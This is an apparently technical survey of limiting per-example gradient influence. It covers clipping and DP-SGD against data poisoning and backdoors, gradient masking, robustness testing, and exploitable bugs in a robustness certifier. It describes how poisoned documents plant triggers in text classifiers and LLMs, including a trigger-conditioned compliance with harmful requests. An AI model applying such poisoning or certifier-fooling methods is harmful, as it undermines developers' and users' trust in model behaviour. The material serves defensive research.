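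Similarly, in a network, the size of the gradient for each layer's weight matrix is the size of the layer's input times the size of the loss gradient at the layer's output. An example that produces large internal features can therefore change the weights a lot, even if the loss has a bounded slope. The earlier results, which assume a total budget for moving the inputs, limit how much the loss can rise but not how much one example can change the weights.

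### Bounded influence in statistics

In 1964, Peter Huber proposed a compromise between the mean and the median. The mean minimises the sum of squared errors, so each observation pulls on it in proportion to its distance from the mean. Huber's loss is squared for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, so an observation's pull stops growing once its error passes the threshold.

The readings 8, 9, 10 and 11 have a mean of 9.5. A fifth reading of 1,000 moves the mean to 207.6. Huber's estimate with a threshold of 2 moves only to 10, because the readings' differences from 10, capped at 2 in either direction, are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which sum to zero. Raising the outlier to a million doesn't change this estimate. Statisticians call this bounded influence, meaning that one observation can shift the result by only a limited amount, however extreme it is.

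Huber's loss caps the error when fitting a line, but a point with an extreme x can still dominate because the parameter gradient is the capped error times x. Clipping limits the length of each point's whole gradient to a threshold C. For a linear model with squared error, this is equivalent to using Huber's loss with a separate threshold of C/‖x‖ for each point. With C = 1, a point whose x has an L2 length of 1,000 gets a threshold of 0.001, so its gradient has a length of at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

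### One clipped step

The standard algorithm that clips each example is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Its designers wanted to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the training data. One step works as follows:

1. Compute the parameter gradient of each example in the batch separately.
2. Shorten every gradient longer than C to length C, without changing its direction.
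3. Add the gradients up, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to each entry of the sum. (σ is called the noise multiplier.)
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

In a batch of 256 with C = 1, one example contributes at most 1/256, or about 0.004, to the average. An unclipped gradient of length 50 would contribute 50/256, or about 0.2. Suppose the other 255 examples have gradients of length 0.5 that point the same way, and this anomalous gradient points the opposite way. It cancels 50 of their combined 127.5, or 39% of the step, without clipping, but only 1, or 0.8%, with clipping.

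Many training recipes instead clip the batch's average gradient to keep training stable, but this does not protect against anomalous points. In the example, the unclipped average has a length of only 0.3, so a limit of 1 would not change it, even though the anomaly has already removed 39% of the step.

Clipping also affects legitimate examples, because the algorithm treats a rare correct example exactly as it treats a poisoned one. Suppose one unusual but correct example has a gradient of 3, while three common ones have a gradient of −1 each. The gradients cancel out, so the weights are already at their best value. Clipping at 1 changes the average gradient from 0 to (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, so training moves the weights away from their best value.

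In a model with a million weights, setting σ = 1 and C = 1 adds noise with a total length of about 1,000/256 = 3.9 to an average gradient whose length is at most 1. The noise points in a new direction at each step and largely cancels over many steps, but it slows learning and lowers accuracy. Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues (2025) explain in *GeoClip* that in private training a low threshold discards useful information, a high one requires more noise, and the best value can change as training proceeds. They compared their method with an adaptive one that sets the threshold at the median length of the examples' gradients, which a handful of poisoned examples can hardly shift.

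### What poisoned gradients look like

Hong and colleagues arrived at gradient shaping by measuring how the gradients of poisoned examples differ from those of clean ones. They distinguish two kinds of poisoning. In a feature collision, the poisoned examples contradict what the model learns from clean data, for instance by pairing a familiar image with the wrong label. In a feature insertion, the model learns something new from the poisoned examples, such as a link between a small mark in the image and a class the attacker chose.

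To create collisions, they blended pictures of coats into pictures of dresses from Fashion-MNIST and kept the label "dress". They trained a linear classifier on 100 of these poisoned images and 10,800 clean images of dresses and coats. The gradients from poisoned images were longer on average than those from clean images and pointed in broadly opposite directions. The contrast in length was greater when they took a network that had already learned the clean images and trained it further on the poisoned set, because its gradients from clean images had become small.

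The insertion attack put a white square in the corner of 1% of the training images and labelled them all "coat". The poisoned images initially produced larger gradients than the clean ones, but the difference faded as the network learned to associate the square with the label, and by the end their gradients were smaller. A defence that detects poisoned images by their large gradients therefore has to act early in training, before the network fits those images well.

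### Clipping and noise against poisoned images and records

Hong and colleagues then tested DP-SGD, and a version based on the Adam optimiser, against three kinds of attack. They measured the loss of accuracy in relative terms, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as a 10% loss.

The mildest attack flipped the labels of random training images in the dress-and-coat task. With poisoned images equal to 40% of the clean data, ordinary training lost 2.8% of its accuracy, while training with clipping at C = 4 lost 1.1%. Adding noise did not help further.

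The defence failed against a stronger attack on the same task, taken from an earlier paper and designed to do as much damage as possible. Accuracy fell by 17.8% with ordinary training and by 21.7% with C = 2. The 4,320 poisons were 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. The classifier fitted these few repeated points first and adjusted only slightly to the clean data afterwards. Clipping limits each copy's influence but not the number of copies. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and removing duplicates would probably have stopped it, though an attacker could vary the copies slightly to avoid this.

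The third attack is targeted. The attacker picks one test image and wants the classifier to get it wrong while everything else works normally. To do this, the attacker takes an image from another class and alters it slightly, so that a person still sees its correct label but the network's internal features for it resemble those of the target. The defender then trains an existing model for 50 more epochs on data that include the altered image. One of the three datasets, Purchase-100, contains shopping records instead of images, sorted into 100 types of customer. These were the results when the attacker used a single poison:

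| Data and model | Training | Attack success | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, linear | Ordinary | 46.6% | none |
| Purchase-100, linear | C = 0.1 | 9.3% | under 10% |
| Purchase-100, linear | C = 4, σ = 0.01 | 9.0% | under 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | C = 1 | 1.3% | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | C = 2, σ = 0.8 | 0% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Ordinary | 50.0% | none |
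| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | C = 0.1 | 21.0% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | C = 0.1, σ = 0.4 | 21.2% | 15% |

The defence works well on the two easier tasks. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the attacks still succeed and accuracy falls sharply. Adding noise reduced this loss of accuracy from 48% to 15%, which is odd because noise normally lowers accuracy. Poor settings for the run with clipping alone may explain this.

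For one of the Purchase-100 targets, Hong and colleagues found that the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean one in ordinary training, but only 1.1 times as long with C = 4 and σ = 0.1, where the attack failed. This is good evidence that the defence works for the intended reason, at least against a single poison.

Attackers who could use several poisons did much better. On Purchase-100, with clipping alone, lowering C from 8 to 0.1 increased the average number of poisons they needed from 1.08 to 5.43, but at least 94.7% of the attacks still succeeded. Adding noise with σ = 0.4 reduced the success rate to 7.1% and raised the average number of poisons to 27.5, but the classifier lost 75% of its accuracy, which made it useless.

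A defender can use DP-SGD for later updates even when training a large model with it from the start is impractical. Using it only during the update, with C = 4 and σ = 0.01, reduced the attack success rate on Purchase-100 from 46.6% to 17.8% for single poisons and from 100% to 61.6% for multiple poisons. Using it only in the original training gave a similar rate for single poisons, 16.7%, but did not reduce the rate for multiple poisons.

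### Text classifiers with a planted trigger

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, tested the same defence against backdoors. A backdoor is a rule that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. The researchers put the phrase "differential privacy" in front of less than 0.5% of the training texts and gave those texts the wrong label.

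The experiment covered three datasets (film reviews, questions sorted by the type of answer, and encyclopedia entries sorted by topic) and three models, ranging from a simple average of word vectors to BERT, a transformer already trained on large amounts of text. In six of the nine combinations, a suitable setting reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. The best result was for a convolutional network on the encyclopedia entries. With C = 0.0001, the attack's success rate fell from 94.9% to 0.8%, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Such a low threshold probably shortens almost every gradient, so that most examples have nearly the same influence on training and rare patterns no longer gain extra influence by producing large errors.

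BERT was harder to protect:

| Data | Success with clipping only | Success with noise only | Success with both | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% | 86.8% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% | 99.2% |
| Questions | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% | 87.4% |

Combining clipping with noise helped much more than either did alone, whereas noise had added nothing against random label flips in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Yet 31% to 45% of the attacks still succeeded, and training took about 2.2 times as long. The defence also worked against triggers that Xu, Wang and colleagues found by examining a trained model, such as "unfunny" repeated three times, but they tested these triggers only on the two simpler models. Unlike the attackers in Hong and colleagues' experiments, theirs used a fixed number of poisons and did not add more to overcome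 the defence.

### Small pushes that add up

A simple model shows why additional poisoned examples can defeat clipping and why backdoors are especially hard to stop. Suppose a linear text classifier has a feature for a phrase that never occurs in clean texts. Clean examples then contribute zero gradient for that feature's weight, so only the poisoned ones move it. With C = 1, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.5, each visit to a poisoned text raises the weight by at most 0.5/256, or about 0.002. To overturn a typical margin of 5, the weight must reach 5, which takes at least 2,560 visits. An attacker can get that many with 256 poisoned texts over 10 epochs, or with 26 over 100 epochs.

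Lowering C to 0.1 increases the minimum to 25,600 visits, but the outcome is the same if training runs long enough, because nothing pushes the weight back. When clean examples use the same feature, their gradients push the weight back as soon as it begins to cause errors on them. Clipping therefore works better against collisions than against triggers that never appear in the clean data.

The attacker's pushes all point the same way, so after n steps their total grows in proportion to n. The random pushes from the noise average zero and partly cancel, so their total grows only in proportion to √n. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore doubles the attacker's total relative to the noise.

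### What differential privacy guarantees

The noise makes it possible to prove a limit on the influence of any one training example. A training method is differentially private with parameter ε_DP if changing any one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε_DP. An outcome can be any property of the trained model, including "misclassifies this image". The guarantee holds whatever the attacker puts in the changed example, even a wrong label. The earlier limit on how far an input can move does not cover wrong labels.

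Each changed example can multiply the probability by at most e^ε_DP, so k changed examples can multiply it by at most e^(k × ε_DP). With ε_DP = 0.5 and k = 3, this factor is e^1.5, or about 4.5. If a classifier trained on clean data would misclassify an image in 1% of training runs, an attacker who changes three examples can raise this to at most 4.5%.

| ε_DP | 1 changed example | 3 changed examples | 10 changed examples |
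|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 148 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 403 | 485 million |

At ε_DP = 0.5, the bound for the same image is 33% with seven changed examples and 54.6% with eight. With ten, it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Covering more examples requires a smaller ε_DP, which means more noise and lower accuracy. Many private models have a much larger ε_DP. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that values of up to 10 give a mild privacy guarantee. At 10, changing even one example could multiply a probability by up to 22,000 without violating the guarantee.

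The simple factor applies to pure privacy. DP-SGD normally gives a weaker guarantee, under which the probability may also rise by a small extra amount δ. For three changed examples at ε_DP = 0.5, the extra amounts add up to 5.4 × δ, which is negligible if δ is one in 100,000. For 20 examples, they add up to about 34,000 × δ, or 0.34, and the factor itself is already too large to be useful.

The guarantee also applies to the probability of a prediction over many training runs, not to a single trained model. To certify a prediction, a defender would have to train many models on the data and count how often they agree. If 99% of them predict the same class and at most three examples are poisoned, training on the clean data would give a different answer in at most about 4.5% of runs. Hong and colleagues' most accurate settings used so little noise that the privacy guarantee was meaningless, so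 their results show that clipping can help in practice but don't certify any predictions.

Another option is to certify the training run itself, without relying on noise. If an attacker replaces k examples in a batch, the average clipped gradient changes by at most 2kC divided by the batch size. A certification method could track every set of weights these changes might produce and check that all of them give the same prediction. But once the weights differ, the clean examples also produce different gradients, which can widen the range of possible weights. If each step widened it by only 0.1%, a deviation in the first step would be about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. This method therefore also tends to cover only a few poisoned points or short training runs, unless the loss is simple enough that the deviations don't grow.

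### Poisons that imitate clean gradients

Clipping limits the length of a gradient but preserves its direction, and some attacks depend mainly on direction. *Witches' Brew* (2020) introduced gradient matching, in which the attacker adjusts poisoned images until their parameter gradients point the same way as the gradient that would train the model to misclassify a target image. Reducing the loss on the poisoned images then also moves the model towards that mistake. The attack succeeded even on ImageNet models that the defender trained from scratch.

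Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons Are Created Equal*, found that when the attacker can change each image only slightly, only some of the poisons in such attacks end up with a gradient close enough to the desired one to matter. These effective poisons move away from the other examples of their class and become isolated in gradient space. Dropping examples from sparse regions of that space during training significantly reduced the success of gradient matching and a second leading attack. This supports Hong and colleagues' observation that poisoned gradients differ from clean ones in direction. But this defense removes suspicious examples, which Hong and colleagues had wanted to avoid because an attacker can design poisons to pass the filter.

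Researchers who study training spread over many computers already knew that a participant who can send arbitrary gradients can ruin a model. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) showed how an attacker might use training images instead. The method starts with a malicious gradient and adjusts an image's pixels until the gradient the image produces resembles the malicious one. The match is usually imperfect, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values and the network has far more weights.

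Bouaziz and colleagues' most effective version of the attack imitates the average clean gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of its normal spread, so the result doesn't look extreme. When poisons made up 1% of each batch, three of four training runs with plain gradient descent diverged. They also tested MultiKrum, a defence that discards the gradients farthest from the others and averages the rest. With 5% poisons, MultiKrum almost always discarded the gradients from cruder attacks, but it kept 91% of the imitations, and the model's accuracy fell drastically.

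With the Adam optimiser, which rescales the average gradient for each weight, the same attack at 1% lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20% poisons, the best accuracy was still 62.1%, although training took 22 epochs instead of 4 to reach it. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test per-example clipping. Adam's success suggests that the divergence depended partly on the size of the steps, in which case clipping would probably have helped too. It would do less against poisons whose gradients have normal length. The attacker in these experiments was also unusually powerful. It knew the current weights at every step and created new poisons each time, which someone who plants data before training begins can't do.

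### A constant number of poisoned documents

The most important recent evidence concerns language models, which train on text that anyone can publish on the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reported the largest experiment on poisoning pretraining data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by random text, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

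The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text for the largest models and 0.0035% for the smallest. The extra clean text barely weakened the attack, as one would expect if clean examples have almost no effect on the weights that respond to the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

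Souly and colleagues did not test per-example clipping, DP-SGD or any other bound on gradients, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a bound would have stopped the attack, but two of their smaller experiments give some indication. When they packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the models needed more of them in total, and they suspect that the attack depends on the number of successive steps that include poison. When they made every step smaller by cutting the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% success rate rose only 4.5-fold, from 20 to 90. Clipping might do somewhat better, since it shortens large gradients more than small ones.

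A privacy certificate would be no help against 250 changed documents, because keeping the factor at 4.5 would require an ε_DP of 0.006 per document. Further training is more promising. In a test where the defender knew which behaviour to correct, a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages became much less effective after further training on 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour, though it didn't vanish completely.

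### Networks that need no clipping

Clipping requires a separate gradient for every example, which takes extra memory and time. It also distorts the average gradient. Béthune and colleagues avoid both problems by building networks whose parameter gradients cannot exceed a known limit.

The method requires a loss with a bounded slope with respect to the scores, inputs of bounded length, and a bounded slope for every layer. Backpropagation multiplies the loss gradient by the slope of one layer after another, so multiplying the bounds in the same order gives a bound on the gradient at each layer's output. A forward pass gives a bound on the length of each layer's input. Multiplying these two bounds gives a bound on the gradient for that layer's weights.

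The table shows how the limit depends on the slope of the layers in a classifier with nine linear layers and no constant terms. The loss has a slope of at most 1, and the inputs have length at most 1.

| Slope of each layer | Limit for one layer's weights | Limit for all nine layers together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/256 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 256 | 768 |

The layers' limits combine as the root of a sum of squares, so nine layers raise the total limit by a factor of 3. A slope of 2 makes the limit too large to be useful, while at a slope of 0.5 the output hardly depends on the input and the network can barely learn. The 1-Lipschitz networks built to withstand altered inputs are therefore also the right ones for limiting the influence of training examples. Orthogonal layers suit both purposes best because they keep the actual gradient from falling far below its limit.

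The length of the input matters as much here as it did for the spam filter. An all-white CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of about 55, which would raise the limit for the nine layers from 3 to 166. Béthune and colleagues therefore suggest shortening long inputs or scaling all inputs to the same length. With the limit at 3, one example, even one an attacker chose, contributes at most 3/256 to the average of a batch of 256.

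For a privacy guarantee, the method still adds noise in proportion to this limit. Béthune and colleagues compared it with DP-SGD on nine datasets of tabular records, using a score where 100 means perfect separation of normal and anomalous records. The scores were mostly close, such as 96.5 against 96.6 on one dataset, but the method's ranged from 7.8 points below DP-SGD's to 8.3 points above. The method also processed large batches faster and with less memory. Its main weakness is that the noise stays the same throughout training while the gradients shrink. One remedy is to clip the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, which takes little memory because it has only one entry per class.

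On CIFAR-10, they used the same layer constraints to train networks with both a privacy guarantee and certified radii, but did not test these networks against poisoning. The limit on each example's influence works like clipping, so many poisoned examples, each with a small influence, could presumably still plant a backdoor. The certified radii would not reveal the backdoor if its trigger were larger than the changes they cover. For example, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background has an L2 size of 4 in a greyscale image, far beyond the radii that bounded networks certify.

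## Testing whether the robustness is real

Training can shrink a network's measured gradient without moving its decision boundary. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, so the network looks robust even though a small input change would still cause an error. Researchers call this gradient masking. Robustness certificates don't depend on attacks, but the program that computes them can have bugs.

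### A flat score next to a jump

Suppose a classifier takes one number, x, and its margin for class A is 2 when x is above 0.95 and −2 otherwise. Lowering x from 1 to 0.95 flips the prediction, but the gradient at x = 1 is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow and a gradient penalty has nothing to reduce.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to make the gradient of any image classifier zero almost everywhere by rounding every pixel to one of 256 brightness levels before the network receives it. The gradient vanishes because the rounded value changes only in jumps. Ordinary image files already use 256 levels, so the predictions on them stay the same. The classifier is as easy to fool as before, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient without it.

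### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of masking is defensive distillation, which for a time looked like one of the strongest defences. It works as follows:

1. Train a network while dividing its scores by a temperature T, such as 100, before converting them to probabilities.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a second network to reproduce these probabilities, again dividing its scores by T.
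4. Use the second network without the division.

To compensate for the division, the second network learns scores about T times as large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the absolute scores on handwritten digits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one with T = 100. If a margin of 5 becomes 500, the loss gradient shrinks by a factor of roughly e^495, and a computer stores the result as zero. The slope of the scores grows by the same factor as the margin, so the decision boundary does not move.

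Raising the temperature of a finished network has the opposite effect and helps just as little. Finlay and Oberman point out that it makes the network's output less steep but also brings all the probabilities closer together, so the gap an attacker has to close shrinks too.

The defence was first tested against an attack that changes a few pixels to make the network classify a digit as a chosen wrong one, and it cut that attack's success rate to 0.45%. The attack failed for superficial reasons. The gradients of the probabilities had vanished, and using the gradients of the scores instead gave all changes in the scores equal importance, although raising a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4%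 of images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels on average, though they had tuned it for distilled networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) followed with three attacks, each using a different measure of the change to the image, which always succeeded against both kinds of network.

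An attacker can also avoid the masked gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to query a classifier for its predicted labels, train a substitute network on those labels, and attack the substitute. Images that fool the substitute often fool the original too. After 800 queries, this method fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon on 96% of images and one hosted by Google on 89%. The fast gradient sign method failed against distilled networks when it used their own gradients, but it worked through a substitute at all three temperatures tested. The substitute had learned a similar boundary without the inflated scores. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence and attributed this to gradient masking.

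In the same experiments, adversarial training with a single gradient step showed a milder form of masking. A network trained on changes of 0.15 per pixel and attacked with changes of 0.3 misclassified 10% of images under a direct attack and 39% under an attack through a substitute model. When the training changes were also 0.3, each attack succeeded on about 1% of images. Training on the smaller changes had apparently done more to make the gradients less useful to an attacker than to move the decision boundary.

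### Seven of nine defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that the problem was common. It examined nine defences recently accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network, but none offered a certificate. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, staying within the perturbation limits set in each defence's paper.

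They needed a different technique for each cause:

- **Steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding.** The attack runs the real network forwards, but on the way back it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation. For rounding, the approximation is to pretend that the step does nothing. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations.
- **Randomness.** If the defence transforms each image at random, one gradient reflects only one draw. The attack averages gradients over many draws.
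- **Very long computations.** Some defences clean the image with an optimisation loop, and gradients passing back through the loop vanish or explode. The attack searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so it can skip the loop.

Without adversarial training, the six broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031.

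### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | The longer attack is getting stuck at a local maximum of the loss |
| An attack through another network beats a direct one | The network's own gradients are misleading, since a direct attacker has strictly more information |
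| Accuracy stays above zero with unlimited changes | The attack is failing, because every classifier can be fooled when any change is allowed |
| Random sampling of 100,000 or more nearby points finds errors that gradient attacks miss | The errors are there, but the gradient doesn't lead to them |
| A much larger ε hardly raises the attack's success | The attack cannot use the extra room |

These signs can reveal masking, but their absence doesn't rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. For example, it doesn't cover the network with aligned gradients described earlier,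 which did far worse once the attack aimed at specific classes.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and looks for a way to measure it, much as validation accuracy reveals overfitting. Testers still have to design a new attack for every suspicious network, which such a measure would make unnecessary.

### How to test a network trained with a gradient penalty

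Apparent robustness from a gradient penalty is especially suspect, because the penalty directly shrinks the gradient that most attacks follow. The usual first test is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks without manual tuning, and an image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all of them.

| Part | How it searches | Weakness it avoids |
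|---|---|---|
| APGD | Follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and shortens its steps when progress stalls | A badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD | Aims at one wrong class after another, using a ratio of differences between scores | Loss gradients that vanish when the scores are large |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the nearest point where a chosen wrong class wins, treating the boundary as locally flat | Raising the loss without changing the prediction |
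| Square | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help | Gradients that carry no information |

Targeted APGD still works when distillation inflates a classifier's scores, because the attack uses a ratio. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio by 100, so its value and gradient stay the same.

After running AutoAttack, a tester should

1. double the number of steps, to check that the attacks have converged
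2. attack through another network and compare the result with the direct attack
3. raise ε until accuracy reaches zero
4. design an attack for this particular defence.

For images, the third step can end once changes of up to half the brightness range are allowed. An attacker can then turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always guessing one class. If measured accuracy is still higher than that, the attack is flawed.

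The obvious way to adapt an attack to a gradient penalty is to use a different loss from the one whose gradient the penalty reduced during training. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks already do this, and its Square attack uses no gradient.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran nearly all of these checks on their ImageNet network, the one that came within five points of adversarial training. These were the results for changes of up to 4/255:

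| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 steps, using the gradient direction suited to L2 changes | 65% |
| 100 steps, through the adversarially trained network | 63.6% |
| 100 steps, directly on the network | 54% |
| AutoAttack | 51.6% |

The attacks rank as one would expect if the network's gradients reliably guide attacks. The direct attack does better than the one through another network, and the direction that matches the norm does better than the one that doesn't. Extending AutoAttack with two more attacks took more than five times the computation and fooled only another 0.08% of images. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as ε rose to 32/255. Most of the measured robustness is therefore probably real, although none of these results is a certificate, and nobody outside the team seems to have published an attack designed for this network.

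Several attacks are necessary to test robustness. When Finlay and Oberman ran four, the ordinary gradient attack found the smallest change that fooled the classifier for most images, but for a significant share of them another attack found a smaller one. Running only the ordinary attack would have overstated the classifier's robustness on those images.

### Why sampled gradients overstate robustness

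CLEVER, a method from 2018, scores a network's robustness at an input by estimating the steepest slope nearby. It computes the gradient at many random points near the input, fits a statistical distribution to the largest values, and uses the fit to estimate the maximum. Finlay and Oberman used the same technique for their estimates.

Goodfellow's rounding example was an objection to CLEVER. Every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER estimates a slope of zero, as if the classifier were constant and therefore perfectly robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, but replacing each jump with a narrow ramp satisfies the theory without solving the problem. If a classifier has a single input feature and each ramp occupies a millionth of the distance between two levels, the slope on the ramps is a million times that of the original classifier, yet 1,000 random samples would miss every ramp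 99.9% of the time.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method uses class scores instead of probabilities, so the vanishing gradients of a saturated output don't affect it, and that its many samples will probably reach beyond a small flat region around the image. It accepts that layers such as rounding remain a concern. This is a fair defence of CLEVER as a diagnostic for ordinary networks, but its result is still an estimate, not a bound. Goodfellow also made the more practical complaint that the method gives no warning when it fails, so a user with a good CLEVER score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate is wrong.

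Such errors also occur without any deliberate trick. Finlay and Oberman's sampled estimate for their CIFAR-10 network with the stronger penalty implied that changes of 8/255 could cause an error rate of at most 55.3%, but their attacks caused an error rate of 58.7%. They acknowledge that the estimate fails on some images because the error of the linear approximation is hard to sample accurately.

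### Upper bounds from the weights

Calculating a bound on the slope from the weights avoids this problem, because the weights determine the slope everywhere. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Leino and colleagues found that this product was several orders of magnitude smaller for networks trained with GloRo's loss than for ordinary ones, and closer to the true slope.

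The product of the computed norms is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if none of them is an underestimate, but power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. It measures how much the matrix stretches one particular vector, and the matrix can't stretch any vector by a factor greater than its spectral norm.

Gram iteration works on the weight matrix M itself. It uses the Frobenius norm, which is the root of the sum of the squared singular values and so is never smaller than the largest of them. Replacing M with MᵀM squares all the singular values, which makes the largest one dominate the sum. Taking a square root for each squaring then gives an upper bound on the original norm. For a matrix that stretches one coordinate by 2 and leaves the other unchanged, with power iteration starting from the vector (1, 1), the two methods give:

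| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both are almost exact after two iterations, but they err in opposite directions. Stopping power iteration after one step in each of ten such layers would make the product 20% too small and every certified radius 25% too large. If the starting vector were (0, 1), power iteration would return 1 no matter how many steps it ran.

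Even with exact norms, the product does not account for how the layers fit together. LipSDP, published by Mahyar Fazlyab and others in 2019, partly accounts for this. It uses the fact that when the input of a ReLU unit changes by u, its output changes by some amount z between 0 and u, so z(u − z) is never negative. Some weighted sums of these inequalities prove a limit on the whole network's slope, and LipSDP finds the weights that give the smallest limit by solving a semidefinite program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

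The earlier network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows the gain. The product rule gives √2 × √2 = 2, although the true slope is 1. Let the input change by d and the outputs of the two units by p and q. The inequalities are p(d − p) ≥ 0 and q(−d − q) ≥ 0. Adding twice each of them to the squared change in the network's output gives

(p + q)² ≤ (p + q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q) = d² − (d − p + q)² ≤ d².

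The output therefore changes by at most |d|, which proves the exact slope of 1.

The program's matrix has a row for every unit in the network, so the computation soon becomes impractical as networks grow. Later methods trade some accuracy for speed. ECLipsE (2024), for example, replaces the single large program with a sequence of small ones, one for each layer. These methods are most useful for checking a network that is already trained. They add little for a network with orthogonal layers, because the product of its layer norms is already 1.

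| Estimate of the slope | Direction of error | Effect on the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Too low | Too large, so unsafe |
| Statistical fit to sampled gradients | Either way | Possibly too large |
| Product of norms from power iteration | Each norm too low, though the product may still be too high | Usually safe, but not guaranteed |
| Product of norms from Gram iteration | Too high | Safe, often very small |
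| LipSDP and its successors | Too high, but closer | Safe and larger, at a higher cost |

### Faults in a certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make GloRo's published reference implementation certify predictions that were not robust.

One fault was in the power iteration. After each step, the code divided the vector by its length plus a billionth, to avoid dividing by zero. The extra billionth is harmless for vectors of ordinary size, but when a layer's weights are tiny, repeatedly dividing this way shrinks the vector. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code returned a norm about 6% too small.

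To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which left the network's scores unchanged. But the code used power iteration only for the layers before the last, so its bound for the whole network became far too small. It reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. Anyone could publish such a network online, and users who checked it with the official code would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

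The code also mishandled ties. To find the runner-up, it ignored every class whose score equalled the highest, when it should have ignored only the predicted class. If all the scores were equal, no runner-up was left, and the code certified the prediction at any radius. The correct radius is zero, because a tied input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs that make every score zero, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for all three of their image classifiers.

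The third fault came from rounding. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, about the smallest that the 32-bit number format represents at full precision, the code computed a slope of exactly zero and certified everything.

### A certifier with a proof

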